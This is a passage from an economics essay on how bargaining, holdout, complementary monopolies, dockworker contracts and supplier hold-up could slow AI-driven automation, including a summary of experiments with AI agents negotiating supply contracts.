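- **The value of money.** Kokotajlo expected OpenBrain to keep its best technology for itself and to outgrow the rest of the world, after which cash would be almost worthless. Davidson thought that ASML's owners could use their money to buy AI and new technology.

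The fourth assumption affects how much a high price is worth to the supplier. If Kokotajlo is right, OpenBrain could pay ASML almost any sum in dollars and give up little of value. A supplier that foresaw this would ask for shares in OpenBrain or access to its AI.

### Competing AI companies and German factories

Bargaining theory also applies to Forethought's example of American AI systems that direct workers in German factories. Suppose AI guidance raises a factory's annual profit by $100 million and costs $10 million in computing. Two companies with equally good AI would undercut each other until the fee was close to $10 million, because even a small profit is better than losing the customer. A single AI company facing a single factory would charge $55 million under Nash's rule. It could probably charge more if many factories made the same product, because a factory that refused would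 have to compete with those that had accepted.

Competition between AI companies helps a factory's owner more when the companies are close in quality. Binmore and colleagues analyse one seller facing two possible buyers, which has the same structure as one factory facing two AI companies. Suppose the better AI adds $150 million after computing costs and the weaker one adds $100 million. If the owner dealt only with the better company, they would split the gain and the owner would get about $75 million. If both companies bid at once, the owner gets about $100 million. But if the better AI adds $300 million, the owner gets $150 million whether or not the weaker company bids.

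If the owner can negotiate with only one company at a time, the weaker company doesn't affect how the gains are divided, even in the first case. The owner's threat to switch isn't credible, because switching would mean splitting a smaller gain with the weaker company. So competition from an AI company six months behind might do little for German owners if AI is improving very fast.

The AI companies might also avoid competing. One objection to Forethought's example is that there may be only a few of them, and that superintelligent systems would be good at coordinating to keep the surplus. The objection's precedent is European traders and governments after 1500, who competed with each other but still took most of the gains from people elsewhere who owned the land and raw materials. This precedent is a weak guide to bargaining because Europeans often used force. Forethought's example also assumes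 that the AI companies have plenty of computing power. If they could serve only some of the factories, the factories would have to bid for the AI, and the fee could stay high even if the AI companies competed.

### Why full information leads to immediate agreement

In the standard version of Rubinstein's model, the second side accepts the first offer. Both sides can work out what would happen if they kept bargaining, and the offer gives the second side as much as it would get by waiting. Delay would shrink the amount they have to divide.

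The price of motors then affects how the two sides split the profit but not how many robots the robot maker builds, assuming they agree on a quantity as well as a price. If the supplier sets only a price per motor and the robot maker then decides how many to buy, a high price can reduce production. The conclusion also leaves aside deals that need the consent of several suppliers and investments made before the talks.

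Even two fully informed parties can delay agreement. If each loses the same fixed sum per round, Rubinstein's model has many possible outcomes, and some involve refused offers. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* shows that delay can also occur when each side's earnings during the dispute depend on how both behave. For example, a motor supplier whose contract is up for renewal might slow its deliveries while the robot maker holds back payments. Even fully rational players may then take a long time to agree, although in some versions of the game they agree at once.

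### What each side hides

A robot maker rarely knows what a motor costs its supplier, and the supplier rarely knows what the motor is worth to the robot maker, so each has a reason to mislead the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that if the possible ranges of the seller's cost and the buyer's value overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal unless an outsider subsidises the parties or someone has to take part at an expected loss. Garratt and Pycia explain in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that each side needs a reward for revealing its true cost or value, and the gains from trade are too small to pay both rewards.

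Suppose the supplier's cost and the robot maker's value could each be anywhere between $0 and $10,000, with every figure equally likely. Even the best bargaining procedure then produces a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $2,500. About 44% of the deals that would benefit both sides don't happen. These are the least valuable deals, so only about 16% of the total possible gains are lost.

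In one procedure that does this well, both sides submit a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the average. The supplier's best strategy is to ask for two-thirds of its cost plus $2,500, and the robot maker's is to bid two-thirds of its value plus $833. If the supplier's cost is $4,000 and the robot maker's value is $6,000, the supplier asks for $5,167 and the robot maker bids $4,833, so they don't trade, even though a deal would have produced a gain of $2,000. If the value is $10,000 instead, the robot maker bids $7,500 and they trade at $6,333.

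The proof doesn't apply if both sides know that a deal is worthwhile. If motors never cost more than $6,000 and are always worth at least $8,000, both sides would accept $7,000 whatever the seller's exact cost or the buyer's exact value. Automation may often create gains this large, as with Binder's robot that pays for itself in six weeks. Deals are more likely to fail when the gain is small or uncertain. Garratt and Pycia also show in a later version of their paper that efficient trade is possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if a change in wealth affects their choices enough.

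Private information can still delay a deal that everyone knows is worthwhile, because a supplier can show it is patient by refusing an offer. Suppose a robot maker and a supplier have $100 million to divide. Each month of delay costs the robot maker $3 million and the supplier either $5 million or $1 million. The robot maker thinks there is a 60% chance that the supplier's cost is $5 million. In one equilibrium of the model that Binmore and colleagues describe, the robot maker offers $40 million. A supplier that loses $5 million a month accepts. One that loses $1 million a month refuses and asks for $45 million a month later, and the robot maker agrees. This supplier ends up with $44 million after the cost of waiting. The supplier that loses $5 million a month would gain nothing by waiting for the $45 million, because it would be left with $40 million, the same amount it gets by accepting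 the first offer.

Here the delay is a month at most, and it occurs only if the supplier is patient. The model also has other equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the robot maker would conclude from an unexpected offer. *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (Rubinstein, 1985) typically narrows these equilibria to one, which depends on how likely the first side initially thinks the other is to be patient. According to the survey, published four years later, a full explanation of real delays "remains elusive". Theory therefore gives good reasons to expect some delay but little basis for predicting how long it will last.

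### Commitment to a tough stance

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Thomas Schelling treated bargaining as a matter of tactics, and his later work stressed the struggle to commit oneself to a favourable position. If a motor supplier could irrevocably commit to not selling below $9,500, the robot maker's best response would be to pay $9,500 immediately, which would give the supplier nearly all the gain.

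Bargaining can fail when both sides commit to incompatible prices. Suppose the supplier's chief executive has publicly promised never to sell below $8,000, and the robot maker's board has forbidden any price above $6,000. Both know that a deal would create a gain of $6,000, but they can't make one unless at least one side backs down. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford, the parties make their demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. They can end in deadlock, and increasing that loss does not necessarily make deadlock less likely. Schelling gave many examples of how hard it is to make an inescapable commitment, and this difficulty should limit how often deadlock occurs.

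Having more at stake may make a bargainer less tough. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, tough bargaining wins a larger share but risks a breakdown or, in another version, a delay. The side with the larger share loses more if the talks fail, so it has less reason to be tough. By this logic, an automated firm that expects to keep most of a very large gain would concede a little more to avoid the risk of going months without motors.

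### AI agents as negotiators

Firms have begun to let AI negotiate with suppliers. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between AI models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba to see how such agents bargain.

In each negotiation, a seller whose product cost $30 a unit to make bargained with a buyer who could resell it for $60 a unit. They had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds and got nothing if they failed to agree. Their prompts included both sides' discount factors but not the best strategy.

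The main experiment tested nine models against copies of themselves in 2,160 negotiations. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time and obtained 95.4% of the possible surplus, before discounting for delay. However, they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideal players with the same information. After applying the discount factors given in the prompts, the surplus was 25% below the maximum when both sides were patient and 39% below it when the buyer was very impatient.

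Leaving delay aside, failed deals caused about a quarter of the loss, and poor contract terms caused most of the rest. The strongest models always reached a deal, both against copies of themselves and in 1,440 further negotiations against strong models from other companies. The weakest group failed to reach a deal 3.2% of the time and accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases.

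Better AI negotiators won't necessarily settle in fewer rounds. More capable models took longer, with 3.25 rounds for the strongest group and 2.75 for the weakest, and some of this delay was profitable. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini negotiated with each other, GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer as the seller and earned $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini in the same role.

The more patient agent got more of the surplus, as Rubinstein's model predicts, but the split was more even than predicted. Buyers got 40% instead of 13% when the seller was much more patient, and 71% instead of 91% when the buyer was much more patient. The experiment's main factors together explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, but a firm still could not predict an individual deal well from patience alone.

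A firm can also tell its agent to bargain as if the firm were more patient than it is. Liang and Xu found that choosing this level of patience well raised the firm's earnings. In the experiment, though, each agent was told the other's discount factor. A real supplier would not see the robot maker's prompt and might not believe that the robot maker could wait.

The losses from delay are weak evidence of how long real negotiations would take. A round between AI agents lasts seconds, and Liang and Xu describe the discounting as a stress test. Three rounds would noticeably delay a motor delivery only if managers had to approve every offer. The experiment also gave neither side an outside option, so it could not test the kind of threat Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about.

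## What happens when many suppliers must agree

A robot maker that has agreed on a price for motors still needs chips, batteries and sensors, and a robot missing any one of these parts is worthless. If a different monopolist sells each part, the four will together charge more than a single monopolist selling all the parts would, even though they would all earn more if they all charged less. And if a project can't start until every supplier has signed, each has a reason to let the others sign first.

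### Four sellers of parts that are useless apart

The French mathematician Augustin Cournot worked out the pricing problem in 1838 using copper and zinc, which together make brass. He imagined that one firm owned all the copper, another owned all the zinc, and neither metal had any other use.

The same reasoning applies to robots. Suppose each of n firms is the only maker of one part, and parts cost nothing to produce. Competing assemblers buy one of each part per robot and sell the robot for P, the total price of its parts. Buyers demand a quantity Q = 1 − P.

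A seller who charges p, while the others charge R in total, earns p(1 − p − R). This is largest when 1 − 2p − R = 0, or p = 1 − p − R. The right-hand side is Q, so each seller's best price equals the quantity sold. All n sellers therefore charge the same price, and p = 1 − np gives:

price of each part = output = 1/(n + 1)

total price = n/(n + 1)

Four sellers each charge 0.2, so the full set of parts costs 0.8 and buyers purchase a quantity of 0.2. One owner of all four parts would charge 0.5 for the set and sell a quantity of 0.5. If a price of 1 stands for $50,000 and a quantity of 1 for a million robots a year, the four sellers supply parts for 200,000 robots a year at $40,000 per set, while the single owner would supply parts for 500,000 at $25,000 per set.

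The single owner would also earn more, 0.25 compared with 0.16 for the four sellers together. None of the four cuts its price, because most of the benefit would go to the other three. If only the motor seller cut its price from 0.2 to 0.1, sales would rise to 0.3. Its own income would fall from 0.04 to 0.03, and the other three together would earn 0.18 instead of 0.12.

How much output falls depends on how buyers respond to price. If every buyer would pay at most $50,000 for a robot, the sellers of its parts could charge a combined $50,000 and still supply everyone, competing only over how to divide the money. Robots that pay for themselves in weeks, as in Binder's calculation, would be closer to this case. But if each seller asks $50,000 for its own part, nobody buys a robot, and no seller can revive sales by lowering only its own price.

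### Markups along a chain

Suppliers can also form a chain, as when a refinery sells to a magnet maker, which sells to a motor maker. According to Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that a chain of monopolies produces less and charges more than one integrated firm would, a result known as *double marginalization*.

With the same demand as before, each firm in the chain sets its price halfway between what it pays and 1, the price at which nobody buys. The first firm charges 0.5, the second 0.75, the third 0.875 and the fourth about 0.94, so buyers take only 0.06.

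| Number of monopolists | Output if all sell to the assemblers | Output if each sells to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

The chain does worse because firms near its start charge more. Such a firm knows that if it raises its price by $1, the firms after it will cut their markups, so the final price will rise by less than $1 and it will lose fewer sales than if those markups stayed fixed.

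Suppliers can avoid both kinds of loss by charging a fixed annual fee and selling each part at cost. They then bargain over the fee, and its size doesn't affect how many robots the buyer makes. Real chains also rarely have a monopolist at every step. Akimitsu argues that a price rise for an input far up the AI supply chain barely changes the cost of the final product, because the input is such a small part of it, and that losing the input is the greater danger. That is plausible for moderate price rises, but if a monopolist charged as much as its buyers could bear, its input would no longer be a small part of the cost.

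### Why each owner wants to sign last

Cournot's sellers post a price and sell to anyone who pays it, whereas owners who hold out can gain by signing after the others.

Suppose a robot maker wants to build a plant on four fields, each with a different owner. The plant would be worth $80 million more than the fields are worth as farmland, but it needs all four. The robot maker buys the fields one at a time, pays each owner immediately, and splits the gain that depends on each deal equally with that owner.

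When the robot maker reaches the last owner, it has already paid for three fields and can resell them only as farmland. The whole $80 million depends on the fourth field, whose owner gets $40 million above the farmland price. Because the fourth owner will take half, the third field is worth only $40 million to the robot maker, and its owner gets $20 million. The second owner gets $10 million and the first gets $5 million, which leaves $5 million for the robot maker.

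Every owner would therefore like to be the last to agree, and if all four wait for the others, no deal is made. The project can also fail before negotiations begin. If the robot maker must first spend $6 million on plans and permits, it would lose $1 million overall, so it gives up a plant that would have created a net gain of $74 million.

In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller described how many shops in Moscow stood empty after the fall of communism while traders sold goods from metal kiosks on the pavement outside. Different agencies and organisations held the rights to sell, lease or occupy the same shop, and a tenant needed the consent of all of them. Heller called such a resource an *anticommons*. It is underused because too many people can keep others out, whereas a commons, such as an open pasture, is overused because nobody can.

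In 2000, James Buchanan and Yong Yoon modeled this contrast using a parking lot whose value to each driver falls as it fills up. The ticket sellers earn the most in total when use of the lot is at 0.5. With four sellers, use rises to 0.8 if a driver needs a ticket from only one of them, and falls to 0.2 if a driver needs a ticket from each. The sellers lose the same amount of income in both cases. The second case follows Cournot's formula again. The model includes owners who set their prices too high, but not owners who hold out to be the last to agree.

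*Efficiency and Property Rights in Land Assembly* (Grossman, Pincus and Shapiro, 2016) treats holdout, the anticommons and complements as a single problem, which also arises in licensing patents for a phone, buying up shares for a takeover and restructuring debt. Distinguishing holdout from complements is still useful for the timing of automation, because a holdout ends when the last owner signs, while separate monopolists reduce the number of robots for as long as they keep their monopolies.

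### Land assembly in the laboratory

Holdout is hard to observe directly because outsiders don't know what a piece of land is worth to its owner. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the values themselves and paying participants according to the deals they make.

In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009) ran six versions of the game, varying the bargaining rules, the number of periods and the cost of delay. Holdout was common under all the rules and, on average, profitable. Both sides began more aggressively when they had several periods to bargain, and less aggressively when delay cost them money. But when participants could keep bargaining, they eventually completed nearly all deals, so they achieved more of the possible gains in games with several periods than in games with one, even when delay was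 costly.

Collins and Isaac (2012) concluded more pessimistically in *Holdout* that holdout can reliably cause large losses and prevent deals that would benefit everyone. Across ten laboratory studies from 2009 to 2016, attempts to assemble land failed in 9.8% of cases on average, but the rate ranged from zero to 59.4%. Negotiations were often long whether or not delay was costly. Most holdouts in the laboratory therefore ended in delay rather than failure, though failure rates varied too widely to support a general forecast.

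In *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem*, Swope, Wielgus and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment in which one buyer bargained with two sellers. Theory predicts that when the buyer must pay each seller immediately, the second earns more, as in the example of the four fields. In the experiment, when one seller earned more than the other under such contracts, it was the first. The sellers knew all the values and delay carried no penalty, which Swope and colleagues acknowledge is unlike most real land deals.

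Buyers seem to earn less when they need more sellers to agree. In Swope, Schmitt and colleagues' *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl* (2009), a buyer needed between one and four sellers, and earned less as that number rose. Making delay costly reduced holdout but left both sides with less money.

### Land and patents outside the laboratory

In a 2016 study of holdout in Los Angeles property sales, Leah Brooks and Byron Lutz found that land sold for 15% to 40% more than comparable land when the buyer went on to combine it with neighbouring plots. The premium suggests that owners captured part of the gain from combining the plots. The study can't show how many projects failed, because an abandoned project leaves no combined plot in the records.

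Heller helped to popularise the fear that biomedical scientists would need so many patent licences that they would abandon promising work. John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed 381 academic biomedical scientists in 2005 and found that none had stopped a project because of someone else's patent, and only about 1% had delayed one. A likely reason is that only about 5% regularly checked whether patents covered their work.

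Scientists had more trouble getting physical materials, such as cell lines, from other laboratories. About one in five said that their most recent request had been refused. A researcher can ignore a patent, at some legal risk, but can't use a cell line that nobody sends. A robot maker likewise can't use magnets that nobody sells it, so the reassuring results on patents probably understate its difficulties.

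### The East Coast dockworkers' contract

Both a supplier's owners and its workers can hold out. A robot factory on the US East Coast would probably import some of its parts through ports where the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents the dockworkers. The union covers ports from Maine to Texas and bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), a group of shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations.

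In October 2024 the dockworkers' union stopped container shipping on the East and Gulf Coasts for three days, in its first coastwide strike since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The strike won a promise of a 62% raise over six years but left automation unresolved, and talks over it broke down in November. The two sides reached a deal in January 2025 and signed the contract on 11 March, after nearly 99% of the union's members approved it, according to Schuler's *Done Deal* (2025).

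USMX's *Master Contract* runs until 30 September 2030 and treats different technologies very differently:

| Technology | Rule |
|---|---|
| Terminals and container-handling equipment "devoid of human interaction" | Banned |
| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Banned |
| Automation or AI for clerical work | Banned |
| New yard cranes that stack containers | Allowed, with at least one operator per crane when the terminal is serving ships and trucks at once |
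| Yard cranes already in use | Allowed, with existing staffing |
| Other new technology | Allowed after an agreement or binding arbitration |

An employer that wants to introduce new technology has to notify the union before buying it and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator has to rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing. The process takes up to about seven months plus the hearing, unless both sides extend it, and each terminal goes through it separately.

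The union can therefore delay partial automation but cannot block it permanently. It had less power in the early 2000s, when employers had to give 120 days' notice and could then introduce more or less what they wanted, according to a union account published by SupplyChainBrain.

The staffing rule for yard cranes mostly affects cost. An experienced operator has earned $54 an hour since October 2026, so 2,000 hours a year cost $108,000 before overtime and benefits. A terminal that expects a large gain from a new crane can pay that and install it. But the contract includes no payment that would lift the bans, so they delay full automation at these terminals until at least October 2030 unless both sides agree to change them.

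Employers have paid for the union's consent before. In 1960, when shipping containers threatened dock work, an arbitration board ordered payments of up to $1 per gross ton on containers that non-union workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. Shipping lines still pay these "container royalties", and containers came to dominate the trade. In a video described in FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*, the union's president, Harold Daggett, put the current contract's cost to employers at $35 billion, compared with $18 billion for the previous one.

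The first major dispute came in April 2025, when union members found semi-automated yard cranes going up in Norfolk without notice, according to the lawsuit covered in Virginia Mercury's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia, CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025). The contract binds the company that runs the terminal, but the company argued that the Virginia Port Authority, a state agency, was buying and installing the cranes. The authority said it had no obligation to recognise the contract. Chirls's *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* reports that a federal court dismissed the suit in February 2026, mainly on technical grounds, and that the union may file it again. If the authority's position holds up, an owner that never signed the contract can avoid part of it.

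The union doesn't regard the matter as settled either. In August 2026 Daggett warned that automation was "around the corner" and urged members to move more containers per hour so that employers would have no reason to automate (ILA, *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September*, 2026). The faster people work, the less an employer gains from a machine, and the less reason it has to pay the union to accept one.

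West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, whose contract forbids it to interfere with employers' right to use labour-saving devices, as the Pacific Maritime Association stresses in its *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025). By 2025 the West Coast had three fully automated terminals and the East Coast had three partly automated ones, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Terminals in the United States*. This fits the idea that the East Coast contract holds automation back. But these six are only 7.1% of US container terminals, and most West Coast terminals have not automated even though they have the right to. Costs and doubtful returns probably explain much of that.

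The West Coast also shows that an indispensable group can be very small. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen, roughly 2% of the workers at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, were negotiating a new contract. They control the terminal gates, and their employers said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). That cargo included equipment for AI data centres. The old contract, already extended once, was due to expire on 20 November, and employers announced a tentative deal the next day, according to Reuters' *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026).

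### Competition and pools

A second seller of any one part helps the buyer a great deal. If two firms make identical motors in Cournot's example, competition pushes the price of motors down to their cost of zero, leaving three monopolists, and output rises from 0.2 to 0.25. If chips and batteries also become competitive, output reaches 0.5, the same as under a single owner. The sensor maker, now the only monopolist, raises its price from 0.2 to 0.5 and earns 0.25 instead of 0.04. Competition in most inputs therefore removes most of the limit on output, but much of the profit goes to the supplier that still has no competitor.

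Competition between sellers also reduces holdout. In Swope and colleagues' experiment with up to four sellers, it reduced both holdout and the total price. A robot maker can create competition by considering several sites, or by designing a plant that fits on any four of five neighbouring fields.

Suppliers could instead merge, or put their patents in a *pool* that sells one licence covering all the patents. In 1856 Singer, two rival firms and the inventor Elias Howe ended a series of lawsuits by pooling the patents needed to make a sewing machine. The usual objection to mergers, that they raise prices, applies when the merging firms sell substitutes but not when they sell complements, so competition authorities have to check which kind of patents a pool contains.

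Getting everyone to join is harder, because the holdout problem moves from selling the parts to forming the pool. Suppose three of the four part makers merge. There are now two sellers, so each charges 1/3 and earns 0.111. The merged firms get 0.037 each, less than the 0.04 they earned apart, while the firm that stayed out almost triples its income. If all four merge and share equally, each gets 0.0625. The full merger benefits everyone, but each firm would do even better if the other three merged without it.

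### Conditional offers

A buyer can protect itself with options that take effect only if every owner signs, so the robot maker never ends up with three expensive fields and no plant. In the four-field example, these options reverse the advantage of signing late. The price promised to the first owner now reduces the gain that later owners can bargain over, so under the same equal-split rule the first owner gets $40 million and the last gets $5 million.

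The robot maker still keeps only $5 million, but it can wait to spend the $6 million on plans and permits until everyone has signed. The owners then effectively share that cost, and the project goes ahead. In the experiment with two sellers, contracts without such conditions led to more delay and more failed deals.

The buyer can also pay owners for agreeing. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment with "refund bonuses", in which owners who accept a conditional offer receive a bonus if too few others accept. An owner who expects the deal to fail therefore gains by accepting. If enough owners reason this way, the deal succeeds and the buyer pays no bonuses. In the experiment, the bonuses reduced the holdout problem, though an owner who is certain that the deal depends on them can still ask for more.

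### Compulsory purchase

Swope and colleagues concluded from their two-seller experiment that fully overcoming holdout may require subsidies or compulsory purchase. A government that can force a sale at market value takes away the owner's power to refuse and any share of the project's gain. Ordering patent owners to license their patents has a similar effect.

Forcing owners to sell can be slow. New London, Connecticut, began proceedings in 2000 to take several homes for a private redevelopment plan, and the US Supreme Court approved the seizure only in 2005. Developers then abandoned the plan, and the land stayed empty for years.

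Government compulsion also works on only some suppliers. A government can take a field, but it can't seize a refinery in another country or the knowledge in engineers' heads, and it can't easily force workers to accept machines. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, the US president can ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days. Joe Biden chose not to do this during the port strike of October 2024. A court order would have reopened the ports temporarily, but it would have given their operators no new right to automate them.

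## Why suppliers may not build enough capacity

High motor prices should attract new motor plants, but a plant takes years to earn back its cost, and its owner has to guess what buyers will pay once it opens. A supplier that expects its customer to force the price down later may never build the plant, so hold-up can slow automation even if the two never have a dispute.

### A plant with only one customer

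Suppose a supplier can build a plant for $60 million to make a special motor for one robot maker. The motors would create a gain of $100 million, so the project is worth $40 million overall. Before construction, the supplier would refuse any deal that paid it less than $60 million. Afterwards, it has spent that money whether or not it sells anything. If nobody else can use the motors and both sides bargain equally well, they split the $100 million evenly. The supplier would get $50 million and lose $10 million on the project, so it doesn't build, and both sides miss out on a share of the $40 million.

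A supplier can be in a weak bargaining position once its equipment is installed, even if many buyers competed for it beforehand. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagine a printing press that its owner installs and leases to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers daily costs of $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to run it. The next-best customer at that site would pay $3,500, so the publisher can push the price down to almost that amount after the press is installed. The owner would still accept, because moving the press elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day.

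The supplier will build if it has a good second customer. If another robot maker would pay 65 for the special motors, the first has to match that price. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, found few hazards in trading unspecialised goods because both sides can easily turn to someone else. Klein and colleagues point out that newspapers usually own their presses, while book publishers, who are in less of a hurry and can use presses anywhere in the country, usually don't. By the same reasoning, any one robot maker poses little risk to a steel mill but a large risk to a plant that makes its custom actuators. The risk is also small while motors are scarce and other buyers are waiting, but it grows when the shortage ends, which may be early in the plant's life.

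Hold-up can also lead a supplier to build a smaller plant rather than none. Suppose that spending k dollars on capacity creates a gain of 20√k dollars. The best plant costs $100 and creates a gain of $200. A supplier that expects to keep half the gain spends only $25, because beyond that point each extra dollar it spends brings it less than a dollar. The gain is then $100, half that of the best plant.

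### When the buyer has to invest

The robot maker faces the same problem with tooling that fits only one supplier's motor. If the tooling costs 60 and the robot maker expects to keep only 50 of the 100, it won't invest.

Both dangers can exist in one relationship. Klein and colleagues give the example of the dies that stamp body parts for one Ford model. If another company owned them, Ford could demand a lower price for the parts because the dies are useless to anyone else, and the owner could demand a higher price because Ford would lose production while it looked for a replacement.

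Suppose the supplier has to invest 60 and the robot maker 20 to earn a combined 100. Both investments would be worthwhile if the supplier received between 60 and 80, but an even split would give it only 50, less than it invested. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) shows that the problem remains even if the parties always bargain quickly and run their plants efficiently, because the loss comes entirely from earlier investments that were the wrong size. Someone watching the negotiations would see only an argument over profits and would not notice that some plants were never built.

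### Plants that may soon be obsolete

Rapid automation adds a risk that a plant will become outdated before it pays for itself. Suppose the $60 million plant makes 10,000 sets of motors a year, at a running cost of $3,000 a set. If the supplier wants a return of r a year and expects the plant to be useful for T years, it needs a price of

running cost + (cost of plant / sets per year) × r/(1 − (1 + r)^(−T))

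| Expected life | Price that repays the plant | Price that also earns 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $3,600 | $3,980 |
| 5 years | $4,200 | $4,580 |
| 3 years | $5,000 | $5,410 |
| 2 years | $6,000 | $6,460 |
| 1 year | $9,000 | $9,600 |

Cutting the plant's expected life from ten years to three raises the necessary price by 36%. If a set is worth $10,000 to the robot maker, as in the earlier example, even a plant that lasts one year could be worth building. When buyers gain a lot from each motor, the risk of obsolescence therefore mainly raises prices, but it prevents construction when they gain little or can't credibly promise to pay.

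Slow construction further discourages suppliers from building capacity. If a motor design stays competitive for three years and the plant to make it takes two years to build, the supplier has only one year to recover its investment.

A plant can keep running long after it has failed as an investment. If an automated competitor starts selling motors at $3,500 a set, the older plant will stay open because each set still brings in $500 more than it costs to make. But that earns only $5 million a year on a $60 million investment. The prospect of better plants therefore discourages new construction without removing existing capacity.

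Obsolescence is a much smaller risk for equipment that pays for itself quickly. Binder's robot recovers its price in six weeks, so a supplier that waited a year for a better model would lose far more than it saved. Mines and power stations take much longer to pay for themselves, but they may also stay useful for longer, because an automated economy would still need copper and electricity.

### Teaching a customer to compete

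A supplier may also fear that the robot maker will learn to make the motors itself and stop buying them. To fit the motor into a robot, the two firms' engineers might exchange drawings, test results and production data. A robot maker with very capable AI could learn more from these than an ordinary customer could. If the supplier expects to lose the business after three years, it needs the three-year price of $5,410, even if its plant would last for ten.

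The supplier could lose more than this one plant, because it also uses its methods to serve other customers. If sharing those methods creates a one-in-four chance of losing other business worth $80 million, the expected loss is $20 million. This has the same effect as raising the plant's cost from $60 million to $80 million, and the three-year price rises to about $6,220.

The supplier can reduce this risk by keeping its best process out of the new plant or, as Davidson believed ASML does, by keeping its secrets offline. But keeping its knowledge off computers may make the supplier's own work harder to automate.

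### Each supplier waits for the next

A motor maker that doubles its output needs twice as many magnets, and the magnet maker then needs more refined metal. Suppose expanding costs the motor maker and the magnet maker 60 each, and brings in 80 for each if both expand but nothing for a firm that expands alone. Both would gain from expanding together, but neither wants to expand unless it is at least 75% sure the other will too.

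In a longer supply chain, each supplier has to be more confident in every other supplier before it expands. If ten suppliers all have to expand, and each thinks every other one is 95% likely to do so, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine others will expand is only 63%, so each waits. Suppliers may put off automation for the same reason. A magnet plant gains little from robots that work all night if its refinery can supply only enough metal for the day shift.

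Development economists call the way out of such a trap a *big push*, in which many industries invest at once although none could profitably invest alone. *Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) models this for a poor country that could replace cottage work with factories. Suppose each industry has 100 workers, factories double what a worker produces but pay 50% more, and setting up a factory takes 20 workers. A lone factory sells goods worth 100 and pays 105 in wages. If every industry builds a factory, incomes rise across the country, and each factory sells goods worth 160 and pays 150 in wages.

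The trap can arise only if firms increase demand for one another's products even while losing money. Murphy and colleagues prove that it can't arise if factories do so only through the profits their owners spend, because an unprofitable factory then lowers income and shrinks everyone's market. In their example, firms that lose money still increase demand by paying higher wages. That assumption fits automated plants poorly, because they pay few workers. But a robot maker that is losing money still buys motors, so its purchases could have the same effect.

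In another version of the model, firms invest now and sell later, so each firm's investment raises income in the period when the others are also selling. This partly applies to suppliers, as long as a rush to build doesn't raise interest rates so much that the new plants become unprofitable.

The version that carries over best involves shared infrastructure, such as a railway, and it holds even in a country fully open to trade. A power line is a modern equivalent. Suppose a line costs 60, and five factories would each gain 10 from it while five others would each gain 5, for a total of 75. If the owner has to charge every factory the same price, it can collect at most 50, either by charging all ten factories 5 or by charging the five that gain most 10. That doesn't cover the cost, so nobody builds the line. Even when a railway or power line would be profitable, its owner has to commit to a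 price before users invest. Otherwise they will expect the owner to take all their earnings later, and they won't build their factories.

Murphy and colleagues also assume that many firms decide without being able to rely on one another. The AI supply chain has far fewer firms at its bottlenecks. Akimitsu finds that one firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging for AI chips. Such firms can negotiate or expand one after another. If the motor maker expands first, the magnet maker gains 20 by following, so the motor maker can reasonably go ahead. But the motor maker then risks hold-up, because the magnet maker can ask for a higher price once the motor plant is built.

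A single large customer can also start the process. Murphy and colleagues cite Colombia's coffee boom in the 1880s, when one industry's demand for transport was enough to pay for railways. A large AI company could do something similar by placing orders at every step of the supply chain.

### Prepayment

In the first example, the robot maker could solve the problem by contributing 30 towards the supplier's plant. When they later split the 100 equally, the supplier would net 50 + 30 − 60 = 20 and the robot maker 50 − 30 = 20.

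But if the robot maker hands over the 30 unconditionally, the supplier will do better to keep it and not build, because building would still cost 60 and earn only 50. The robot maker can avoid this by paying in stages as construction proceeds.

Prepayment moves part of the construction risk to the buyer, which loses its money if the supplier goes bankrupt or the plant never works. It also does not settle the later price. If the supplier turns out to bargain better and takes 80 of the 100, the robot maker will have paid 30 to receive 20.

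### Purchase guarantees

A buyer can instead promise to buy a certain quantity for several years, or to pay even if it doesn't need the goods. A promise about quantity alone is not enough, because the buyer could still force down the price.

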